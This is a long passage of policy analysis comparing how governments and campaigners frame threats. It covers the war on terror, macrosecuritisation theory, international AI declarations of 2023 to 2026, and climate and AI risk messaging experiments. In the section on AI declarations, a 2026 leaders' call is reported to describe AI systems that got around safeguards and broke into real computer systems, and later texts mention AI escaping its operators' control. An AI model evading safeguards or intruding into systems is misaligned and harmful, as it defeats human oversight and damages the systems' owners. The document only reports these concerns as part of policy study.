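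It is difficult to say how much Britain's picture of the enemy affected its policy, because a trading country with a colony on the Chinese coast had good reasons to prefer any description of communism that allowed it to deal with Beijing. But the case does show that an ally can accept the idea of a unified threat for one purpose and ignore it for another, since Britain sent soldiers to fight Chinese troops in Korea while keeping diplomats in Beijing.

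### How "terror" joined al-Qaeda to Iraq

The George W. Bush administration described an enemy in some ways broader than world communism. Nine days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Bush told Congress that the war on terror began with al-Qaeda but did not end there. In January 2002 he called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil". That September he said people "can't distinguish between al Qaeda and Saddam" when they talk about the war on terror.

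The argument for including Iraq had several steps. Its president, Saddam Hussein, had supported terrorists, and the administration believed that he had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. He might give such weapons to terrorists, who had just shown that they were willing to kill thousands of Americans. So removing him would help prevent another September 11, even if he had no part in the first. Each step could be challenged, but people who thought of terror as one enemy could accept the conclusion without going through most of them.

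In *Shaping Public Opinion*, Amy Gershkoff and Shana Kushner (2005) analysed Bush's speeches from September 2001 to May 2003. They found that he consistently mentioned Iraq alongside terrorism and the September 11 attacks, usually without claiming outright that Saddam had helped plan them. They also found almost no debate about this framing in the New York Times' coverage of the speeches. They compared the speeches with opinion polls and concluded that the framing, and the lack of a competing one, did much to produce American support for the war.

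Other polls make this conclusion less certain. According to Gallup, 52% of Americans already favoured sending troops to remove Saddam in February 2001, before the attacks. The share rose to 74% that November, fell to 53% by August 2002 and stood at 64% just before the invasion. Support was highest before most of the speeches about Iraq. Scott Althaus and Devon Largio (2004), in *When Osama Became Saddam*, showed that within days of the attacks many Americans would blame Saddam if a pollster suggested his name, although very few named him unprompted. Bush may have mostly sustained a suspicion that already existed.

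Belief in a connection between Iraq and al-Qaeda went along with support for the war. In *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, Steven Kull, Clay Ramsay and Evan Lewis (2003) asked Americans whether investigators had found clear evidence that Iraq was working closely with al-Qaeda, whether American forces had found weapons of mass destruction, and whether world opinion favoured the war. All three claims were false. The war had the support of 23% of people who believed none of them, 53% of those who believed one, and 86% of those who believed all three. Some people probably supported the war first and later came to believe claims that justified it, so the difference likely overstates the effect of the beliefs. The figures also cover all three claims, only one of which linked Iraq to al-Qaeda.

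Once the war became unpopular, officials went back to describing a broad enemy. Rosenberg quotes a memo in which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his staff to "keep elevating the threat". In another, Rumsfeld said he wanted Americans to realise that violent extremists surrounded them.

### Why the allies divided over Iraq

NATO's members declared the September 11 attacks an attack on all of them, using the alliance's mutual defence clause for the first time. The declaration was conditional on evidence that the attack had come from abroad, and they confirmed it three weeks later, after an American briefing about al-Qaeda. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder of Germany then risked his government in a confidence vote to send troops to the military campaign that followed. Less than a year later, he ran for re-election opposing a war in Iraq.

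Pew Research Center's surveys suggest that people in allied countries accepted the war on terror but did not think that Iraq belonged in it.

| | Supported the American-led war on terrorism, 2002 | Supported war in Iraq, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | 59% |
| Britain | 69% | 39% |
| France | 75% | 20% |
| Germany | 70% | 27% |

Support for the wider war on terrorism fell after the invasion of Iraq, but 60% of people in both France and Germany still favoured it in May 2003. Opposition to the invasion therefore did not come only from opposition to fighting terrorism or to the United States. However, the two questions differ in more than the enemy, since "fighting terrorism" includes police work and bank investigations. Americans also supported invading Iraq less than fighting terrorism, by 30 points. The gap was the same in Britain, 43 points in Germany and 55 in France.

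British support for the Iraq war depended on more than concern about Saddam. In polls by the British firm MORI shortly before the war, about three-quarters of Britons said they would support it if inspectors found proof of hidden weapons and the United Nations Security Council approved. Only about a quarter would support it with neither. The description of Saddam as a danger was the same in both cases, and a better slogan about terror would not have supplied the proof or the vote these people wanted.

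Governments did not always follow public opinion. The leaders of Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland backed Bush, although Pew found 81% opposition in both Spain and Italy. Polish leaders wanted American protection from Russia, which gave them a reason to support the United States that had little to do with Iraq. France, Germany and Belgium briefly blocked NATO from even planning the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory.

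Ascherson contrasts Tony Blair's loyalty to Bush with Clement Attlee's decision to fly to Washington in December 1950, after Truman hinted that he might use nuclear weapons in Korea. Attlee's Britain was broke and dependent on American aid. If Ascherson is right that it was still the more independent ally, material dependence cannot fully explain which allies go along with an American picture of the threat. Leaders also matter, and allies with a similar stake can make different choices.

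A government's support for an ally can be fragile when its own public strongly opposes that support. Spain's governing party lost an election in March 2004, three days after Islamist bombers killed nearly 200 people in Madrid, and the new government withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq. Anger about Iraq was only part of the reason for the defeat, because the outgoing government had also blamed the Basque group ETA for the bombing.

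### Kilcullen's argument for separating enemies

David Kilcullen, an Australian army officer who later advised the American command in Iraq, thought that treating terrorism as a single enemy could help al-Qaeda. His *Countering Global Insurgency* (2005) described dozens of local conflicts, each with its own grievances, in places such as Chechnya, Indonesia and the southern Philippines. Al-Qaeda tried to combine them into one war by providing money, training, propaganda and a story about a worldwide attack on Muslims. A government that also treated them as one war was, in effect, spreading al-Qaeda's story.

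Kilcullen called his alternative "disaggregation", which meant cutting the links that let local groups act as parts of a global movement and dealing with each group's grievances separately. A fighter who wanted autonomy for his province might accept a political settlement, while one who wanted a worldwide caliphate would not. Wedge strategists had reasoned similarly when they wanted to divide communist governments, but Kilcullen was dealing with many small armed groups, and he hoped to isolate the organisation that connected them.

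Kilcullen thought that a global insurgency linked the conflicts and that those links were worth cutting. His argument is therefore about when conflicts that really are linked should be handled with separate policies. Local groups from Nigeria to the Philippines later pledged loyalty to the Islamic State, so the links were real, but many of these groups kept fighting for local aims.

Kilcullen's strategy of disaggregation might also have made coalitions easier to hold together, because an ally could help in Afghanistan without endorsing a war in Iraq. Canada and Germany did this. But Kilcullen designed the strategy for fighting insurgents and did not test it as a message on voters or allied governments. Allies may accept a list of local conflicts more easily, though their parliaments may care less about it.

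### Macrosecuritisation

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed a general theory of such overarching threats in *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations* (2009), building on their earlier concept of securitisation. A leader securitises an issue by claiming that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and justifies measures they would not normally accept. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience agrees, and without that agreement it is only a "securitising move".

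A macrosecuritisation is a claim that something larger than one state, such as civilisation or humanity, is under threat, and it groups many smaller security problems under that threat. During the Cold War, for example, a coup in one country and a labour dispute in another could both become part of the contest between communism and capitalism. Buzan and Wæver compare these claims by the level at which they operate, how many kinds of issue they cover, and how fully their audiences accept them. A claim can be very broad even if hardly anyone accepts it.

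According to the theory, governments can have a selfish reason to adopt another country's enemy. After September 2001, Russia described its war in Chechnya as part of the war on terror, and China did the same with its repression in Xinjiang. Each got some protection from criticism by linking a local conflict to the American cause. This made the coalition look larger without making its members want the same things. Governments can also abandon the shared picture of the threat when it stops helping them, as many did over Iraq.

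Buzan and Wæver's examples suggest that a claim lasts longer when powerful states promote it, when it fits dangers that local leaders already care about, and when no rival claim explains those dangers better. The Cold War met these conditions unusually well because two superpowers kept confirming each other's warnings. In 2006, Buzan doubted that terrorism would play the same role for as long. Nathan Sears argued in a 2023 University of Toronto thesis that governments often fail to act together even on dangers to all of humanity, because great powers put their national security and rivalry first.

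The theory is better at organising cases than at predicting them. Scholars can usually say afterwards whether an audience accepted a claim, but the theory includes no advance standard for how much acceptance is enough, or for whether signing a declaration counts.

### What governments have signed about AI

International declarations on AI offer a chance to compare many governments' reactions to written texts. The table covers six of them.

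| Text | Main subject | Main request | Governments that signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Severe risks from the most capable models | Shared research and more meetings | 28 countries and the European Union | None of the leading AI powers |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Access, innovation, work and energy | Broad cooperation | 58 countries | United States, Britain |
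| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Access, skills, growth and trustworthy AI | Voluntary cooperation | More than 80 countries | None of the leading AI powers |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Advanced models that evade safeguards | Mandatory testing and a possible new institution | 22 leaders | United States, China, Britain, France |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Common evaluations and incident reports | Six at first | United States, China |
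| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Theft of sensitive technology by "hostile actors" | Protection of supply chains | Ten countries | China, France |

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models. They were particularly concerned about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, and also mentioned bias and privacy. They agreed to study the risks and to build policies that could differ between countries, so signing committed them to little. Britain had chosen whom to invite, so the 28 signatures are weak evidence of how many countries would have accepted the text.

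The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 had a much wider agenda. The portion carried by CNW (2025) covers public-interest AI projects and an observatory for AI's energy use. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that the event included almost no discussion of risk, with speakers dismissing existential risk as science fiction and saying little about current harms. The summit is therefore poor evidence about the effect of presenting a danger as many risks, because its organisers listed mostly opportunities and projects rather than dangers.

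ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) reports that China, India, Japan and the European Union supported the AI Action Summit's statement. The signatory list in Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* has 73 entries, and the last 15 are organisations, including UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. Britain refused to sign. According to TVC News, its government told reporters that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests Britain may have been defending the approach taken at Bletchley.

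Breadth alone cannot explain why Britain refused to sign the Paris text, because a year later it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which had similar themes and no stronger treatment of national security. The United States also refused the first and signed the second. The two governments may have disliked particular phrases in the Paris text, and Britain may also have wanted to stay close to a new American administration that was openly hostile to AI regulation.

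The narrower texts of autumn 2026 can be compared in a similar way. In September, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which describes AI systems that had got around safeguards and broken into real computer systems. According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), the call's 22 signers included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The signers asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

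France did not sign the September call. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris Call, which covers much the same dangers and praises the September call by name as groundwork for cooperation. Germany and Australia, which had supported the September call, were not among the Paris Call's first signers. These differences are easier to explain by who hosted the meeting, who was invited and who wanted credit than by how governments see AI. Leaders from only eight other countries joined Macron's video conference, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, and the list of participants included no official European Union representative.

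The number of signers of the Paris declaration is uncertain. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new supporters, so the three governments may have joined late. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

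The Paris Call covers only AI, but it presents several risks rather than one enemy. It separates dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, from the risk that AI systems escape control. It names no adversary and gives governments, companies and researchers a share of the responsibility. Many of its promises are worded so that signers can avoid acting. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and signers will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that the call sets no shared limits on risk. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says he agrees with the call's content but expects it to fail without regulators to enforce it.

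The companies that signed could accept this vagueness more easily than a licence requirement. Even so, Google and Meta stayed out, as did the United States, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

### Accepting the danger and rejecting the remedy

The American position shows that a government's refusal to sign is weak evidence of how it views the danger. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Yet Bessent had said in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. In June Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme giving the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. His administration evidently saw some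 of the same dangers as the September signers, but it objected to an international body with power over American companies.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) identifies four dangers that recur in policies from Washington to Beijing: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. It argues that governments could agree on tests and incident reports for these four while continuing to compete over everything else. They began cooperating on civil aviation and nuclear safety in a similarly practical way.

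This is plausible, but similar worries in separate national documents are weaker evidence than a common text that rivals have signed. The article introduces all four dangers as undisputed risks, yet acknowledges that the fourth is the most debated. It also supports a report by the Strategic Foresight Group that proposes such an agreement, and stressing the overlap helps make that case.

In Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, a more sceptical scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that powers compete to define the danger because the definition favours some of them. Warnings about "frontier models" make American companies essential partners in control, a focus on ethics suits Europe's experience as a regulator, and calling safety a "global public good" supports China's case against Western dominance. On this view, a single agreed picture of AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary.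 The description of the United States already looked dated in 2025, when its government was playing down existential risk. However, a country's preferred definition can change with its government and still serve its interests.

Critics of AI companies reject the shared picture for a different reason. Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch responded to the September call by saying that politicians were losing control of AI companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he proposes enforcing existing laws and threatening executives with prison instead of spending years on a global agreement. Twenty-two governments could agree to control "models" partly because the word left open how harshly they would treat the firms that make them.

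The San Francisco Declaration comes closest to naming an enemy. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists its signers as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes their aim of keeping sensitive technology from "hostile actors", but the quoted passage does not identify those actors. American officials may have had China in mind, while a signer that trades heavily with China could think of criminals or a hostile neighbour. In return for signing, the signers also hope to share in American investment and supply chains.

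Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported both this declaration and the September call, so they evidently did not feel they had to choose between a danger from hostile people and a danger from the technology itself. Countries may have to choose when a text would commit them to more. Under the "terror" label, each ally could fight the terrorists it feared most until Washington asked it to join the invasion of Iraq.

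Britain will probably face this problem first. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He hopes for a "pact" on common standards, and according to a Politico report summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, he would need approval from both the United States and China. China would reject a text that treated it as the hostile actor, and the United States, judging by its current position, would reject one that gave an international body power over AI companies.

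## Climate change and the problem of a danger without an enemy

Climate change is a good test of whether a danger needs an enemy to win public support, because it has no obvious one. Its causes include power stations, cars, cattle, cement works and cleared forests, and almost everyone contributes a little. Its effects are local, so one town may prepare for floods while another runs out of water. Some companies profit from the causes, but none aims to warm the planet. Researchers have also tested dozens of ways of describing climate change, some on tens of thousands of people.

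Psychologists suspect that people respond weakly to climate change partly because it has no culprit. In a 2006 newspaper article, Daniel Gilbert of Harvard argued that human brains evolved to watch for other people's hostile intentions, and that Americans would have made global warming a top priority if a dictator had caused it. In 2012 Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff added that people judge unintended harm less harshly than deliberate harm. They also argued that people who feel accused of causing climate change look for ways to deny responsibility.

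Whether the public response to climate change is weak depends on the outcome measured. In the 63-country trial described earlier, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that belief in climate change averaged about 86% and support for policies against it averaged 72%, but willingness to share information about it was only 57%. No intervention increased tree planting. People evidently don't need an enemy to believe that climate change is dangerous, though the averages may be too high for whole populations because many participants came from online or convenience samples.

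Political groups can also differ in what they believe about climate change without differing much in what they do about it. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide in 60 countries* used data from 51,224 people in the same project and found that liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did and supported policies against it more, but did not do significantly more of the tree-planting task. If having a culprit helps, it probably helps most with getting people to act.

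### Messages that name a culprit

A cleaner test would compare two messages that differ only in whether they name a culprit. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested 17 interventions of about five minutes each on 31,324 Americans, with a control group that watched a video about tying knots. Participants could then promise to do things such as join a march. They could also take real actions, such as donating money or writing a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative.

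In one intervention, a scientist explained that the oil company BP had popularised the "carbon footprint" to move attention from big polluters to ordinary people. Another used short stories, including one about a senator who blocked climate spending to protect his wife's financial interests and one about protesters who won a ban on dirty stove fuel. A third blamed the participants' own country, stressing that "We Americans" were responsible for a large share of past emissions. The table compares these three with a message about health that blamed fossil fuels but no particular actor. The letter percentages are converted from the odds ratios in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplementary materials.

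| What participants saw | Who was to blame | Willingness to join a pro-climate campaign (0–100) | Share who wrote to a representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knot-tying video (control) | Nobody | 47 | 41% |
| BP and the carbon footprint | Fossil fuel companies | 51* | 44% |
| Stories of hope and anger | Powerful people and institutions | 52* | 45%* |
| Shared guilt | Americans | 49 | 38%* |
| Threat to health | No particular actor | 52* | 38% |

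\* Significantly different from the control group, without correction for the number of comparisons.

Naming a powerful culprit made people no more willing to join a campaign than the health message did. More people wrote letters after hearing about BP or the senator than after reading about health or American guilt, but this is only weak evidence of a difference. The BP video did not significantly increase letter-writing compared with the control, and the researchers directly compared only the most successful interventions with one another. The BP video also urged viewers to organise, and the stories included successful protests, so blame may not have caused the difference. None of the four interventions significantly increased the number of people who said they had signed a petition.

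Campaigners who blame all of society for a problem are also accusing their audience, and people may respond by doing less. The drop in letters with the guilt message fits Markowitz and Shariff's argument, but it was small and could be a chance result among so many tests.

The intervention that produced the most letters described climate change as a threat to the American way of life and protecting the environment as patriotic, without naming an enemy. About 47% of participants then wrote to their representative. Another intervention appealed to the purity of national parks and described pollution as desecration. It increased donations by 7% of the maximum possible amount. Among Republicans, whom most of the interventions barely affected, it also increased a combined measure of donations and willingness to leave banks that fund fossil fuels by 7 points. Both messages gave people something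 to defend, which may provide some of the motivation that political speakers expect an enemy to provide.

### Calling it a war

A speaker can also supply an opponent through word choice, without accusing anyone. The Conversation's *Communicating climate change* describes a 2017 test of this by the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau. They asked 3,000 Americans to read a short fictional news article about efforts to reduce emissions. Some read about a "war against" climate change and others about a "race against" it, with matching verbs such as "combat" and "go after". A third group read about climate change as an "issue". The researchers also varied whether the emissions targets were in the near or distant future.

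People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race. They also agreed more with the scientific evidence and were more willing to change their own behaviour. These differences appeared whether the targets were near or distant. Flusberg and colleagues suggest that war reminds people of death, struggle and the consequences of losing, which makes them more eager to avoid defeat.

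This experiment is one of the closest tests of adding an enemy while keeping all else the same, but comparing war with a race exaggerates the benefit. People who read about an "issue" tended to fall between those who read about a "war" and those who read about a "race". The race metaphor may therefore have weakened the article as much as the war metaphor strengthened it, and a campaigner who replaced ordinary language with war language would probably see a smaller gain. The experiment also measured beliefs and intentions, not policy support or action. A "war on climate change" makes the climate the opponent and doesn't identify which companies to regulate.

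*War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018), a later review, concluded that the effects of war language depend so much on context that general advice for or against it is misguided. Comparing climate change to a disease can also help. Kaitlin Raimi, Paul Stern and Alexander Maki found that people who read this comparison were more likely to accept the scientific explanation of climate change's causes and consequences than people who read a different analogy or none. The comparison needs no enemy, and it resembles linked framing because a disease can have many symptoms and one underlying cause.

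### Health, security and the economy

Campaigners often try to reach new audiences by presenting climate change as a different kind of problem. Teresa Myers and colleagues tested this in *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions about Climate Change* (2012). They randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read a news article about the risks to the environment, public health or national security, and the benefits of acting. The health article was the most likely to make people hopeful. The security article seemed to anger some people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, which is a problem for campaigners who hope to win over sceptics by talking about security.

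*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Bernauer and McGrath justified climate policy by the risks it would reduce, the jobs and innovation it would create, the communities it would strengthen, or the health problems it would prevent. The justifications made no statistically significant difference to people's support for climate policy, their intentions to change their behaviour, or their willingness to act as environmental citizens. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the larger estimates for policy support were negative, but these were not statistically significant either.

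Climate Home News contrasted these results with the earlier finding about health. Both can be right, because an article can make people more hopeful without changing which laws they support. Bernauer and McGrath also copied parts of a 2012 study by Paul Bain and colleagues, but failed to reproduce its finding that economic and community benefits could motivate people who deny climate change.

Bernauer and McGrath think that most people have already heard too many competing claims about climate change for one more paragraph to matter. People's views also depend on political ideology, income and social norms, which a new justification does not change. Bernauer and McGrath expect framing to work better on people who know little about an issue or have weak opinions about it. If they are right, descriptions of AI would have more influence while opinions about it are still forming.

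Later evidence on economic benefits is also discouraging. In the 2026 megastudy, a message about growth, jobs and better health did not significantly change any of the combined measures of public, political or financial action. People who saw it were slightly more likely to share a video and gave slightly more money. The message about health threats made people more likely to promise several actions, such as talking about climate change and joining a march, but did not significantly increase petition signatures or letters.

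All of these experiments compare one subject with another, so readers get an equally unified message whether they read about asthma and heatstroke or about melting ice. The results suggest that changing the subject rarely helps much, but they do not show what happens when a speaker presents several subjects together. Bernauer and McGrath recommended testing such combinations.

Changing the subject from climate to security may work better on legislators, who sometimes need a reason they can give their voters. In 2017, 106 members of Congress, including 11 Republicans, wrote to President Trump to demand that he recognise climate change as a threat to national security. The Republican-controlled House voted to keep a requirement that the Pentagon report on which military sites climate change would affect. Rosenberg considers this a real success for the security argument but warns that it could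 push aside other needs, such as protecting workers from extreme heat. The reporting requirement was also modest, since it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

### Alarm, anger and opportunity

Rosenberg argues more broadly that stressing the climate threat has often failed to produce action. Politicians and experts have spent decades describing devastating consequences, and more recently a "climate emergency", but the laws passed have not matched their warnings. The problem has complicated causes and no single antagonist, and no single actor can fix it. Its size can also make people give up. Rosenberg quotes a comedian who compared it to a gambling debt, where a person who owes $1,000 plans to repay it but a person who owes $1 million expects to die.

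Party politics makes this worse. When President Joe Biden called the climate crisis an existential threat, he added that it affected red and blue states alike. Trump responded by calling Biden's electric car policies "environmental extremism" and disloyal to American workers. Trump could therefore offer voters an enemy, the people proposing the remedy, while the danger Biden described had none.

Rosenberg's history cannot show that the warnings caused the failure, because climate laws also have powerful opponents and visible costs. Without the warnings, Congress might have done even less. Experiments provide more limited evidence. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) involved 10,527 people. Telling them that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change reduced their misperceptions of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and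 slightly increased their belief in climate change. Adding that scientists also agree it is a crisis brought no further benefit, but it does not seem to have done harm either.

Threat and anger can sometimes mobilise people. In the 2026 megastudy, some participants read that a growing number of Americans in both parties were angry about climate inaction. They became more willing to talk about climate change, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and to join a political campaign, by 4 points. Others read about storms, droughts and heatwaves, the unfairness of who would suffer, and possible solutions. About 46% of them wrote to their representative, compared with 41% of the control group. Neither message significantly increased petition signatures. Both messages also contained more than threat or anger, so a campaigner who used only the frightening part might do worse.

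Rosenberg suggests trying economic opportunity instead, as the Biden administration did when it promoted clean energy as a source of jobs and a way to compete with China. The poor results for messages about economic benefits count against this. In the megastudy, persuading people that their actions would work was more successful. Participants learned about successful campaigns and were told that taking action could make them happier and help them make friends. This increased a combined measure of spreading awareness by 10 percentage points and a measure of political action by 6 points. Follow-up experiments suggested that confidence in collective action and positive emotions both contributed.

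Even that intervention did not significantly increase letters to representatives. Writing a letter to a future generation, which had raised policy support most in the 63-country trial, appeared to reduce letters to representatives in the megastudy, from 41% to about 37%. Perhaps people who had just written one letter did not want to write another. Goldwert and colleagues also followed up with participants two weeks later and found no lasting effect on action, but only about a quarter replied, so the follow-up could have missed smaller lasting effects.

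Raising alarm might divide people, which is one reason to hesitate before doing it, but Georgarakis (2021), in *Updating in Parallel under Threat*, found little sign of such division. In four experiments on 9,110 Americans, covering terrorism, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters, people moved slightly in the direction of the information they received, whatever their politics. Information about one policy area usually did not affect opinions about unrelated policies, but emotionally strong material sometimes did. This suggests that a speaker who alarms people about one harm cannot count on their support for measures against another, unless people see a connection between the two or the message is very emotional.

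A danger without an enemy might also be safer to talk about. Rosenberg expects that warnings about climate change won't produce the xenophobia that warnings about China can. This is plausible, but frightened people may still find someone to blame. The University of Leeds' *Understanding normative change to address the climate emergency* lists research by Viktoria Spaiser and colleagues on whether people with authoritarian attitudes displace their anger about climate change, and on how susceptible Britons are to ecofascism.

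### Combining several measures in one law

When campaigners have no enemy to unite people against, they can try to build support with a policy that gives each group something it wants. The Green New Deal, which American progressives proposed in 2019, combined cuts in emissions with jobs, housing and health care. Its supporters hoped this would attract people who did not think of themselves as environmentalists.

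*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested the idea on 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. In the first experiment, each person saw three pairs of policy packages and chose one package from each pair. A computer chose the contents at random, including the social and economic programmes, the carbon tax, the costs and the sponsors. The researchers could then measure the effect of a job guarantee, for example, by comparing how often people chose packages that included one with how often they chose packages that had no economic programme.

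| Addition to the climate package | Effect on how often people chose it | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 points | No clear loss |
| Affordable housing | +11 points | No clear change |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 points | No clear loss |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 points | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 points | Loss |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 points | Loss |
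| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 points | No clear loss |

Democrats accounted for much of the gain. Health insurance and free tuition also appealed more to Black and Hispanic Americans than to white Americans, and most of the social programmes increased support most among people with low incomes. Middle- and high-income Americans were mostly indifferent or slightly favourable. Depending on what it contained, a bundle could therefore make the coalition more diverse by race and income but also more partisan.

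Higher energy bills could cancel these gains. Raising a household's monthly bill by $35 instead of $10 reduced support by 12 points, as much as a job guarantee added, and raising it by $55 reduced support by 21 points. A second experiment included measures aimed at the fossil fuel industry. Ending the industry's subsidies increased support, mainly among Democrats. Closing coal plants by 2030 won over Democrats but lost about as many Republicans. People who are willing to blame an industry may still not support every measure against it.

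Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*. They asked 2,521 Americans how strongly they supported four climate policies, such as a carbon tax and subsidies for research. One group rated these policies alone, and the other groups rated them with an extra policy. Adding infrastructure or economic redistribution made no significant difference to support. Adding measures for women, racial minorities and marginalised communities reduced it by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and adding a pause on new environmental regulations reduced it by 8.

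Adding social justice measures put off conservatives without making liberals significantly more supportive. Adding the pause on regulations lowered support by about 12 points among most liberals and did not raise it among conservatives. It narrowed the gap between the two sides only because liberals liked the package less. Marshall and colleagues suspect that people give more weight to the part they dislike than to the part they like. Averaging can make a weak item dilute a list of harms, and it might have a similar effect on a list of policies.

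The two teams asked different questions, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Bergquist and colleagues made people choose between two packages, even if they opposed both. Their results show which additions make one package more attractive than another, but not whether more people would want it to become law. Marshall and colleagues came closer to measuring that by letting people oppose everything, but they gave no information about costs or sponsors. The contents also differed. A job guarantee offers something to almost anyone who might lose work, while a commission to monitor the effects on marginalised communities offers most people little.

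The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 bundled clean energy subsidies with cheaper prescription drugs and help with health insurance. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Much of the clean energy investment then went to Republican districts, but a Republican Congress ended or cut back many of the subsidies in 2025.

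## Tests of AI risk messages on the public

If framing works best while opinions are weak, as Bernauer and McGrath expected, campaigners may not have long to influence views of AI. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, drawing on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports that the public has already formed strong and mostly protective views about AI.

Most researchers who have tested AI risk messages compared messages about different harms, such as human extinction and job losses. Each of these messages describes one kind of harm and neither has to name a culprit, so a message about extinction isn't necessarily more unified than one about jobs. These tests can help a campaigner decide which harms to talk about, but they provide much less evidence on whether to present those harms as one danger.

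### A ranking of 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

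Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In the simplest way of scoring it, they subtract the number of times people chose a message as the least compelling from the number of times people chose it as the most compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose that three people each see the same four messages:

| Message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
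|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Children | 1 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Weapons | 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Extinction | 0 | 2 | −0.67 |

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores add up to zero and show only how the messages compare with one another. If the researcher replaced the weapons message with one so weak that all three people chose it as "least", the score for extinction would rise from −0.67 to 0 without the extinction message becoming any more persuasive. The ranking could look the same whether all four messages moved people to act or none did.

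In the real test, held over two days in October 2025, messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

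Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can lower the average considerably. This happened with the mental health theme, where people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero. A better-written message about extinction might also have scored higher, but the results were consistent across groups, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic.

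Like other ranking exercises, this one had no control group, and participants had no chance to act on the messages by, for example, signing a petition. In two experiments on persuasion by chatbots, with 14,779 participants, the chatbots raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. The ranking is therefore good evidence of which messages Americans prefer, but weaker evidence of which would lead them to act.

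### Psychological objections to talking about extinction

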